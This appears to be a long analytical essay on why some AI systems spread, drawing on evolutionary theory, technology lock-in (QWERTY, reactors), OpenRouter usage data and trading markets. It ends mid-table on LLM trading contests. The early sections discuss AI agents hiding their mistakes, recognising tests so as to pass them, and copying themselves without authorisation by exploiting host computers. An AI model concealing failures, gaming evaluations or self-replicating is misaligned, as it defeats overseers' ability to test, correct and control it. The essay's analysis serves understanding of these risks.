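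Boudry is right that these people are breeders, but who does the breeding matters to designers. A developer who releases a docile coding model and later finds criminals using a version adapted for break-ins has lost control over how that model spreads, and it is little help to the developer or the victims that other humans now have that control.

Boudry argues that deception reduces an AI system's fitness because when a lab finds that a model deceives people, it retrains the model and selects against the behaviour in later releases. He cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who found that models have scored better on alignment tests over time and that competition gives companies a reason to develop better alignment tools.

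He also thinks much apparent deception is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a human character would deceive. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a language model in use has nothing at stake, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

That last claim is doubtful. A single running copy may have nothing to gain, but if agents that hide their mistakes keep more customers, hiding mistakes will become more common even if the agents have no goals.

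### What tests can miss

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and such testing is poor at finding rare but catastrophic failures. They call this testing "phenotypic", after the biologists' word for an organism's observable traits.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks, at random. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks will see no failure with probability

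0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90

so the agent has a 90% chance of passing. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. Testing it on 30,000 tasks would cut the chance of missing the problem to about 5%, but only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. An agent that recognised tests, as Volkswagen's software did, could pass any number of them.

Boudry responds that breeders always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years by observing them, without understanding genetics. But a breeder who misses a bad temperament in a puppy has one dangerous dog, whose offspring will appear slowly and differ from each other, while a developer who misses a fault in a model may ship the same fault to every customer on the same day.

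Müller and colleagues also cite two studies as evidence that the ecosystem scenario could be near. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly prompted to. In the other, language models exploited weaknesses in the computers that hosted them to copy themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say that the abilities provide a route to uncontrolled evolution. The studies weaken any argument that depends on AI being unable to copy itself, but they don't show that such copies could find computing power and persist for generations while people tried to remove them. Boudry expects defenders, helped by well-behaved AI, to keep up, as they have with computer viruses for decades.

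The remaining disagreement is about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulation before the danger is obvious. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, citing countries that suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots when the disease caused far more of them. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides are closer on policy than on the likelihood of the threat.

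### Does correction outweigh spread?

Most of this dispute concerns the relative size of the two terms in the Price equation. Boudry relies on the second term, the changes that people make between versions. Müller and colleagues worry that the first term, differential spread, will favour traits that those changes fail to remove.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how hard it can be to tell the terms apart. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones, and songs became simpler in three different versions of the model:

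- Learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them accurately on average.
- Learners picked teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable.
- Learners preferred teachers with elaborate songs, but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway.

The graphs of average complexity looked almost identical. The rising alignment scores that Boudry cites are ambiguous in the same way. Scores might be rising because buyers are dropping deceptive models, or buyers might prefer models that mislead them while labs remove the behaviour faster than it spreads. In the second case, the scores would look just as good until the labs relaxed their efforts.

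Suppose that agents which conceal failed tasks look more reliable, so that differential spread raises the average rate of concealment by 0.2 percentage points per round. Suppose also that retraining lowers the rate by one point in every copy it reaches. If r is the share of use that retraining reaches, the total change is

0.2 − 1 × r

and concealment falls as long as retraining reaches more than a fifth of all use. If tests find only half of the problem and retraining removes only half a point, it has to reach more than two fifths. A company that runs its models on its own servers can update all of them at once. It can't update copies that other people have downloaded.

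Correction can also affect which systems spread. Müller and colleagues refer to a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how easy it is to control. If retraining makes an agent slightly less useful, uncorrected copies may spread faster and gradually displace it, much as a careful developer loses market share to its rivals. Developers could prevent this by correcting those copies too, or buyers could by turning against them. If retraining makes the agent more useful, as it may when customers want reliable reports, correction and competition favor the same agents, and Boudry's optimism looks well founded.

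Neither side measures these terms, and real systems don't always fit one scenario. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another PNAS letter, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking a system for five properties: whether it can copy itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether something produces variation in them, whether some versions do better than others, and whether it has access to outside computers and tools. A trading agent that rewrites its own instructions and stays in use only while it makes money could have all of these except the ability to copy itself. People would then still control its reproduction, though they would control less of what it passes on.

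### When a rival sets the standard

Control over copying means less when a buyer can't afford to choose differently. Suppose two trading firms can each use a cautious agent or a bold one, with these yearly profits in millions of dollars:

| | Rival uses cautious agent | Rival uses bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses cautious agent | 10 | 5 |
| Firm uses bold agent | 12 | 7 |

A firm earns more with the bold agent whatever its rival buys, so both firms buy it and earn 7 million each, although each would have earned 10 million if both had bought cautious agents. People made every decision and foresaw the result. By Boudry and Friederich's standard this is domestication, but neither firm wanted the outcome.

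Boudry and Friederich recognise that competition can produce outcomes nobody intended, but they cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that it need not. Those industries differ from a direct contest such as war. Airlines compete for passengers, who want to arrive safely, whereas an army competes against an enemy that is trying to destroy its equipment and will not reward it for using a more careful drone.

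The argument from varied tastes is also weaker in competitive settings. Dog breeds diverged because some owners wanted hunting dogs and others wanted lapdogs, but trading firms all want profit and so may choose similar agents. Contests can make the process more Darwinian in one respect. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition, in which one individual's offspring leave less room for another's, is a core feature of clear cases of Darwinian populations. If an army with a fixed budget orders more of one drone, it has to order fewer of another, so the drones compete in this way even though officers make every purchase.

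Boudry and Friederich consider it pointless to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding it by giving it floppy ears, because the breeder's taste already explains the ears. They use the example for a different purpose, but it suggests a useful question about an AI system in a contest: does the buyer's taste explain the purchase? If cautious and reckless owners all end up with the same agent, or go out of business, their tastes explain very little and the contest explains most of it.

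A buyer's preferences matter more when the buyer can afford to lose more money. Suppose a cautious AI agent costs a firm 2% of its revenue. A firm with a 20% profit margin can keep the agent and still make 18%. A firm with a 1% margin would lose money, so it has to switch agents, find savings elsewhere or eventually close. If people are still choosing which systems spread, firms with comfortable margins should use different agents from struggling firms, and the difference should reflect what their owners say they want.

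## The view that timing, distribution and fit outweigh performance

An AI system can spread because it arrived early, came with software people already had, or suited their work. On this view, such advantages often matter more than performance. That would count against both of the other views, because the most widely used systems might be neither the strongest competitors nor the ones people would pick if they could choose again.

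The view comes from economists who study how technologies compete. Some technologies have *increasing returns to adoption*, which means they become more useful to each user as more people use them. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railways: a railway benefits more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same gauge. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that if every firm in a market had increasing returns, the market would go to whichever firm got a good start. But that left open which firm it would be.

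### How an early lead can decide a market

The economist Brian Arthur modeled this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper he later developed into a much-cited 1989 article. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys once. Half of them (type R) would prefer A if nobody else used either technology, and the other half (type S) would prefer B. Each buyer also benefits from everyone who has already bought the same technology.

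Suppose that buyers value their preferred technology at 10 more than the other, and that each earlier adopter adds 1. If n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already bought A and B, the values might be:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R buyer | 20 + n_A | 10 + n_B |
| Type S buyer | 10 + n_A | 20 + n_B |

A type S buyer gives up their own preference and buys A when

10 + n_A > 20 + n_B, so n_A − n_B > 10

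Once A is 11 buyers ahead, everyone buys A, and every sale makes its lead larger. This is lock-in. In general, it happens when

lead > preference gap ÷ benefit per adopter

Before that point, A's lead goes up by one whenever an R arrives and down by one whenever an S arrives, like the running score in a game of coin tossing. One technology is certain to lead by 11 eventually, which takes 11² = 121 buyers on average. Nobody can tell in advance which technology will win, even with perfect knowledge of what buyers want.

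A small head start matters a lot. Suppose A begins five buyers ahead, perhaps because it launched a month earlier. Since each new arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, its expected value stays at 5. If p is the chance that A wins, then

11p − 11(1 − p) = 5, so p = 16/22, or about 73%

Lock-in doesn't by itself mean that buyers ended up with the worse technology. In this example the two are equally good overall. Arthur thought that in the most common real case, people sensibly adopt a technology and then conditions change. Suppose the first 11 buyers are all type R and the next 100 are all type S. The first S buys A because it is worth 10 + 11 = 21, compared with 20 for B, and the other 99 do the same. Every buyer made the best choice available at the time, but if all 111 had bought B, each S would have been 10 better off and each R 10 worse off, a net gain of 1,000 − 110 =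 890.

A product that would have been worth more in the long run can lose even when all buyers have the same preferences. Suppose product A is worth 20 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while product B is worth 15 plus 2 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. The hundredth buyer gets 20 + 99 = 119, but would have got 15 + 198 = 213 if everyone before had chosen B. An AI system that started out slightly worse but improved faster with use could lose in the same way.

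Performance still counts in Arthur's model. If the performance gap between two technologies is 100 instead of 10, the weaker one needs a lead of more than 100 adopters to shut out the better one. Lock-in is also slow when each adopter adds little to a technology's value for others. If each adds only 0.01, overcoming a gap of 10 takes a lead of more than 1,000 adopters, which random arrivals would take about a million buyers on average to produce. A new technology would probably replace both before then.

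The model also leaves out several ways to escape lock-in, since buyers never switch and sellers can't cut prices or pay customers to move. Arthur found that the two technologies can go on sharing the market if the benefits of adoption eventually level off. Applying the model to AI therefore requires knowing how much users gain from others using the same system and how hard it is for them to switch.

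### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to a typewriter designed by Christopher Sholes. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce jamming. Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout. Its mechanics moved R to the top row so that salesmen could impress customers by typing "TYPE WRITER" without leaving that row.

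QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with probably no more than about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors had already found ways to avoid jamming, and some sold machines with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, even the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY.

David attributes this to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's layout. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard most offices had, and offices then chose it because most typists knew it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists would have had to retrain. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could leave for another firm. David concludes that competition led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system".

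David argued that QWERTY was the wrong standard by comparing it with the keyboard layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently found that faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. After a search they described in "Typing Errors" (*Reason*, 1996), they found a copy of the Navy report in a Vermont farmhouse that was the headquarters of an organisation promoting the Dvorak keyboard.

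The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak layout, and their speed rose by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. However, the report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the starting scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent and was serving in the Navy, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

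A better-controlled government test in the 1950s found the opposite. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. The groups were small, but an advantage as large as the one the Navy reported should still have been visible.

Liebowitz and Margolis also looked at typing contests. According to popular histories, Remington's layout prevailed because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won a contest with it in Cincinnati in July 1888. But newspapers of the time reported many other contests. A few weeks later McGurrin won again in New York, typing 95.8 words a minute to a rival's 95.2. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout.

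Liebowitz and Margolis take these contests as evidence that QWERTY faced real competition and that no other keyboard could surpass it. The second claim is doubtful because the Caligraph did at least as well in some of the reported trials. The speeds are hard to compare because the texts and rules differed. But if contests had decided which keyboard prevailed, one would expect a clearer record of QWERTY typists beating everyone else.

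David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, accused the critics of arguing in a circle. One critic had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David replied that the question assumes markets always correct their mistakes, which is the point in dispute. David also asked why people who suspect a large market failure must prove it, while people who think it is small need not. These are fair points about the burden of proof, but they aren't evidence that Dvorak's layout is faster.

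Part of the disagreement is about what counts as lock-in. According to a reference article on FindLaw, lock-in requires that a better alternative exists, that people know about it, and that switching takes little money or effort. Under that definition, typists who stay with QWERTY because retraining takes too long are not locked in. But the definition hardly matters to the question of which systems spread, because a better system can fail to spread whether or not the difficulty of switching counts as a market failure.

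*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that QWERTY was about the best solution its designers could have found in 1873 to a serious but temporary problem. This fits Arthur's case of changing conditions. The evidence as a whole suggests that an early lead can decide between keyboards of similar quality, but not that it can keep out a much better one.

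Laboratory experiments have produced similarly mixed results. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) describes an experiment in which the economists Hossain and Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one worse than the other. In sixty runs, the participants never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a head start. *Platform selection in the lab* reproduced this result, but found that people often failed to coordinate on the better platform after small changes to the payoffs that should not have affected anyone's best choice. People also did worse overall when the inferior platform began with a monopoly.

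### Reactors and corn

Nuclear reactors may be a stronger case, because the early lead came from one very large customer, the US Navy. Most power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the core. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, writes that light water dominates the market although people consider it inferior to other designs. He attributes this largely to the Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. Light water was far ahead when power companies began buying reactors, and it was entrenched by the time competing designs were ready.

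The Navy was a breeder in the sense used earlier, since it picked a design for its own purposes. But its choice then shaped the market for power companies, which had different needs. A military AI system might spread into civilian use in the same way, leaving civilian buyers with a design that suited the military.

It is hard to know how good the other reactors would have become with the same investment. Arthur makes this point about steam cars, which lost to petrol cars after a few petrol designs pulled temporarily ahead between 1896 and 1898. Petrol engines then received most of the development, so their later superiority doesn't prove that they were the better choice at the start, though nobody can show that steam would have won. If use improves a technology, its performance is partly a result of its spread as well as a cause of it.

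Hybrid corn spread in a way that fits this view less well. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why American farmers in some areas took up the new seed much earlier and faster than others. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the data for each area:

share of corn planted with hybrid seed = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, b is how fast adoption approaches the ceiling, and a reflects how early it began. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ln 81 ÷ b years, or about 4.4 years if b is 1 and 8.8 years if b is 0.5. The curves explained at least 98% of the variation, according to *Hybrid corn*, AcaWiki's summary of the study.

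Griliches found that profit explained a good deal of all three differences. Where hybrids raised profits more, farmers adopted them faster and more farmers eventually adopted them. Seed companies also entered an area sooner when they could expect to make more money there. The subtitle of *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes the differences between areas to how profitable the seed was to use.

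This supports the case for performance, as long as performance means profit to the person using the technology. Distribution and fit also mattered, but mostly because they affected profit. A hybrid that grew well in one state might do badly in another, and farmers couldn't buy seed that nobody sold nearby. Griliches's curves also describe the pace of adoption better than its causes. Decades later, Griliches was not entirely happy with a formula in which adoption simply rose with time. He had also tried one in which adoption depended directly on profit.

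Corn differs from keyboards in two ways that matter in Arthur's model. A farmer's harvest doesn't depend on which seed the neighbours plant, so farmers gain little when others adopt the same seed. Farmers also buy seed every year, so they can soon replace a bad choice. Where both are true, an early lead should fade and the more profitable option should spread.

### What happens when a new language model comes out

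A company can switch between language models from one request to the next, and its results depend little on what other companies use. But its programmers may have spent months adjusting their instructions and tools to a particular model, much as typists practised on a particular keyboard.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied how customers responded to three new models in early 2025, using data from OpenRouter, a service that lets apps use hundreds of models through one connection. Fradkin measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

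| New model | Change in its use | Change in use of comparable models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Rose quickly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, rivals showed no clear change |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Rose quickly and overtook the comparison models | No clear fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Rose quickly, but stayed below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear fall |

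All three had an initial jump that levelled off within a few weeks. This is strong evidence against a QWERTY-like barrier on OpenRouter, since customers were willing to try something new. It is weaker evidence that better models replace worse ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly lost users to a new release, which came from the same company, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had substantial use in two popular coding apps.

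Performance and price didn't fully explain which models people used. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, against 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its extended reasoning. Gemini also cost less, at $1.25 per million tokens instead of $3, but people still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude might have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or that customers liked the brand or used coding tools that worked especially well with it. Timing may be a simpler explanation. The data end on April 11, about two weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached OpenRouter, and the first version there limited how much customers could use it.

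Fradkin interprets the lack of a clear fall in rivals' use as a sign that new models expanded the market. That may be right, but a model can keep all its users and still lose share. Total use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens a day in January to over 250 billion in April, so a model that stayed at 10 billion tokens a day would have gone from about 20% of use to less than 4%. If spread means growth in share, the older models were declining even when their customers stayed.

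Many customers also used several models at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek and others also had substantial use. The chat app Shapes Inc relied mainly on small, cheap models, while users of SillyTavern, an app for talking to fictional characters, mostly chose DeepSeek and Claude. People who use two models don't have to decide which is better overall, so a new model can spread without being better overall than the old one.

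Arthur describes how two cotton-spinning machines, the ring frame and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient, but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton, so the better choice depended on which cotton a mill could get.

### Price, quality and early users

In a much larger study, *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic from the 13 months to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They conclude that no single model suits everyone. This conclusion favours OpenRouter's business, but their data give it considerable support.

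Cheaper models had hardly more use than expensive ones. Across all models, a price 10% lower went with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model at half the price would have about 4% or 5% more. The variation around this average was enormous, as these examples from the study show:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Total use (Gemini 2.0 Flash = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 155 |
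| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.94 | 145 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | $0.39 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | $34.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 0.02 |

A low price isn't enough to make a model widely used. Qwen 2 7B, a small model, was the cheapest of the six and the least used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was used about 50% more.

Aubakirova and colleagues infer that quality often matters more than cost. That is plausible, but their comparison plots only price and use, not quality. Claude's popularity at a high price might reflect quality, reputation or convenience. The flat average also doesn't show what would happen if one company cut its prices. Better models tend to cost more, and the customers they gain through quality could offset those they lose through price, even if every customer cared a lot about price.

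The study has more direct evidence about timing. It groups users by the month they first tried a model and counts how many were still using it later. Most groups shrank quickly. But about 40% of people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in their fifth month, a considerably higher share than among people who joined later. For GPT-4o mini, only the group that joined at launch stayed in large numbers.

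Aubakirova and colleagues think these early users had a problem no previous model could solve. Once a new model solved it, they built their software around that model and had little reason to switch. This would make being first valuable, but only for a model that could do something new. Another possible explanation is that people who try a model in its first month are keener or have more suitable work than those who come later, and might have stayed whenever they joined. Even in the most loyal groups, about 60% of users had left by the fifth month, so the lock-in was much weaker than QWERTY's.

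A model can also become popular without keeping its users. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most heavily used models in the study, even though it had no especially loyal group of users. Some DeepSeek users left and then came back, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

Early leads did not last long among open models, which anyone can download. In late 2024 two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-model use, but a year later no open model had more than 25%. Chinese open models rose from a weekly low of 1.2% of all OpenRouter use to nearly 30% in some weeks, and the company MiniMax went from nothing to substantial use in one quarter. In Arthur's terms, either users benefited little from others using the same model, or new models were good enough to outweigh that benefit.

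Fit appears to matter more than an early start. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Claude models, while role-play and casual conversation often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. The best model for writing software is not necessarily the one people choose for interactive fiction. Distribution may also matter. Customers used xAI's models mainly for programming until late November 2025, when role-play and academic work increased. At about the same time, some consumer apps began to offer an xAI model for free. The timing suggests that the two changes are connected, but a few weeks of data are not enough to establish this.

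### How far the evidence reaches

OpenRouter's data cover only part of the market, leaving out people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app, companies that run models on their own computers, and firms that buy directly from a developer. Fradkin notes that Cursor, a popular coding tool, doesn't appear to use OpenRouter. Programmers and people chatting with fictional characters are heavily overrepresented.

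Usage on OpenRouter probably makes lock-in look weaker than it is elsewhere, because the service's main attraction is that it makes models easy to swap, which should appeal to people who want to swap them. A bank that has spent a year getting one model through its security checks would find it much harder to change. Somebody whose office software comes with a built-in assistant may never compare it with another. The OpenRouter customers who stay with older models are therefore more informative than the many who try new ones.

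Benchmark scores also differ from contest results. In a trading contest, a weaker model can lose money to a stronger one. A company that uses the second-best model to write its software may work a little more slowly, but it doesn't lose money directly to an opponent.

Suppose a company has built a product around one model, and switching to another would cost $60,000 in programming and testing. A new model would earn it an extra $10,000 a month, but the company expects a better one in four months. It would gain only $40,000 before then, so it waits. If the next release raises the advantage to $20,000 a month, four months of use are worth $80,000, and the company switches, having skipped one generation.

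A trading firm that loses $100,000 a month by keeping an outdated model would recover the same $60,000 in under three weeks. Timing and habit should therefore matter less where losses are large and the firm can tell that its model is causing them. An army may have even more to lose, but it can be slow to change if it lacks adoption capacity (the money and organisation needed to use a new system well).

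## Whether winning trading systems take over markets

A trading system that makes money has more to trade with the next day, without anyone having to choose it. If its owner reinvests the profits, its share of the market's capital grows while the losers' share shrinks. By contrast, a drone that wins a battle spreads only if an army orders more like it. If performance in contests determines which AI systems spread in any setting, the effect should be easiest to see in trading.

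### How accurate traders gain wealth

According to the *market selection hypothesis*, traders with accurate beliefs win money from traders with inaccurate ones until prices reflect the accurate beliefs. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes it as an old argument of the Chicago School of economics that people often wrongly attribute to Milton Friedman.

Each day, one of two events happens, A or B. One security pays $1 if A happens and another pays $1 if B happens. All traders consume the same fraction of their wealth each day and divide the rest between the two securities according to their beliefs, so a trader who thinks A has a 60% chance puts 60% into the security for A. The price of each security is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and each trader's share of the wealth changes like this:

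new share = old share × probability the trader gave to the event that happened ÷ price of that event

This is the replicator rule again. A trader's fitness is the probability the trader gave to the outcome that happened, and the market price of that outcome is the average fitness.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of happening. One trader believes this, another thinks the chance is 50%, and each starts with half of the wealth, so the security for A costs 55 cents. The accurate trader's share rises to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or about 54.5%, if A happens, and falls to 0.5 × 0.4/0.45, or about 44.4%, if B happens. The accurate trader loses wealth on four days out of ten, but the ratio of their wealth to the other trader's still grows by about 2% a day on average. Starting with only 1% of the wealth, the accurate trader would need about 230 days to reach half.

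That growth rate comes from a standard measure of how far a belief is from the truth, the Kullback-Leibler distance. If p is the true chance of A and b is the trader's belief, the distance is

I = p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

For the trader who believes 50%, I is about 0.020. For the accurate trader it is zero.

If no trader is right, the one with the smallest distance ends up with nearly all the wealth, and this can make prices less accurate. Suppose the true probability of A is 60%, and two traders with equal wealth believe it is 50% and 70%. Their errors cancel out, so the security for A costs 60 cents, which is exactly right and more accurate than either trader's belief. But the first trader's distance is 0.020 and the second's is 0.023, so over several years the first trader gains nearly all the wealth and the price drifts to 50 cents.

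### When mistaken traders survive

The argument requires complete markets, where traders can bet on every event that matters to them. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley show that only beliefs and patience determine who survives in such markets. Other things being equal, traders survive if they update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and considered the truth possible from the start. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) extends the analysis to traders who learn and who care about how much others consume. It largely confirms the market selection hypothesis and finds that a single trader survives in the long run.

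Patience matters because a trader who consumes less has more to invest. Blume and Easley combine it with accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln β − I

A trader whose index is below the market's highest eventually loses almost everything. If the accurate trader reinvests 96% of their wealth each round, their index is ln 0.96, or about −0.041. If the trader who believes the probability is 50% reinvests 99%, their index is ln 0.99 minus 0.020 for the mistaken belief, or about −0.030. The mistaken trader wins, and the price settles at the wrong level.

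The owner of an AI trading system decides how much of its profits to reinvest. A firm that pays out most of its agent's profits to shareholders could therefore lose ground to a firm that has a worse agent but keeps the profits in the business. Selection would then depend partly on the owner's dividend policy.

In incomplete markets the hypothesis can fail altogether. An agent that correctly foresees a crash gains nothing from it if nobody sells a contract that pays out in a crash. Real markets also have borrowing limits and transaction costs. Removing such restrictions may reward accuracy more fully, but it doesn't necessarily make the market better. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to judge whether the restrictions leave people better off when traders' beliefs differ.

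Mistaken traders may also survive because accurate ones invest too similarly. In the model in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), every rational trader works out and holds the same best portfolio. Each irrational trader puts everything into one randomly chosen asset. Most irrational traders do badly, but when an unforeseen change ruins the best portfolio, it ruins all the rational traders, while a few irrational ones happen to hold an asset that survives.

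This model depends on a rare event, a shock large enough to wipe out a diversified portfolio. It is still relevant to AI because firms that use the same language model may make the same mistakes on the same day. A system could win for years, spread to most of the market and then fail at every firm using it at the same time.

### The race to trade on old prices

High-frequency trading offers a test of these ideas with real money. The firms involved use automated systems to trade within millionths of a second, and one of their main contests is a race to reach an out-of-date price. It works like this:

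1. A firm offers to sell shares in a London fund that tracks American stocks, at £10.00 each.
2. The price of American stock futures jumps in Chicago. The fund is now worth £10.02, so the £10.00 offer is out of date, or "stale".
3. The seller sends the exchange a message to cancel the offer. At almost the same moment, other fast firms send orders to buy at £10.00.
4. The exchange's computer handles the messages one at a time, in the order it receives them. If a buyer's order is first, that buyer gets shares for 2p less than they are worth and the seller loses 2p a share. If the cancellation is first, all the buyers fail.

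No firm in this race has secret information. Even if they all see the Chicago price at the same instant and have the same equipment, one will still win, because the exchange must process messages one at a time.

Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so researchers could see which traders won but not whom they had raced against. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion, including those about failed attempts. They looked for races, in which several traders tried to take or cancel the same offer and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

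| | Finding |
|---|---|
| How often | 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, Britain's largest companies |
| How close | The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading | About 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume |
| Value of a race | About £2 on average |
| Three most active firms | 55% of wins and 66% of losses |
| Six most active firms | 82% of wins and 87% of losses |

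The average gap was longer, at 79 millionths of a second, according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021). Some finishes were so close that small random delays inside the exchange decided them. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The money comes from the firms that posted the stale offers. They protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay more to trade. Without the races, the cost of trading immediately would be about 17% lower.

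The worldwide figure is less certain than the London ones because it comes from applying nine weeks of data from one exchange to very different markets. Under other definitions of a race, it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The cost to an ordinary saver is tiny, about 50p on a £10,000 trade.

### Why rivals have to keep up

Suppose six equally fast trading firms share £60 million a year, so each earns £10 million. One of them spends £4 million a year on a faster connection and wins every race, which leaves it with £56 million and the others with nothing. The others then buy the same connection. Each firm wins a sixth of the races again, but now earns £6 million after paying for the connection. All six are worse off than before, but any firm that gave up the connection to save the £4 million would lose every race and earn nothing.

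The public gets very little in return: prices in London adjust to news from Chicago a few millionths of a second sooner. Aquilina and colleagues distinguish this race for speed from the move to electronic trading, which made trading considerably cheaper, mostly in its early years. In an earlier paper, Budish and two other economists traced the waste to the rule that exchanges process orders one by one, and argued that processing them in frequent batches would remove the reward for being slightly faster.

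The race for speed is a clear case of emulation, in which firms copy a rival's successful method for fear of falling behind. Fast systems spread because they won, whatever firms thought of the expense. Within about ten years, firms went from measuring their speed in thousandths of a second to millionths or even billionths. They built microwave links between financial centres, moved their trading programs from software onto specialised chips and rented space beside the exchanges' computers. Aquilina and colleagues cite research finding that faster firms earned significantly more.

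But no single firm took over. The three most active firms won many races but also lost many, as one would expect if their rivals had caught up. Extra capital doesn't help much either. In the earlier example, a winner can buy only as many shares as the stale offer contains, so a firm with ten times the money would make the same profit. In Blume and Easley's model, by contrast, traders can always invest more on the same terms, which is a large part of why one of them ends up with everything.

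Slow firms also survived. In Aquilina and colleagues' model, a slow firm that posts an offer loses every race over it, but stays in business by charging enough on its other trades to cover the losses. This fits their data, in which traders outside the top six posted about 58% of the offers taken in these races. The study covers too short a period to show whether the same firms stay on top from year to year.

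### Language models as traders

Judgement is harder to compare than speed. Several groups have tried to compare the judgement of language models by giving each model the same sum of money and the same instructions.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that only two made a profit. In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong began a similar test with ten models, each starting with $100,000 and trading mainly currencies. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) gives the results after six weeks.

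| Model family | Alpha Arena, first season | Hong Kong test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | +22% | +9.9% |
| DeepSeek | +5% | −15.1% |
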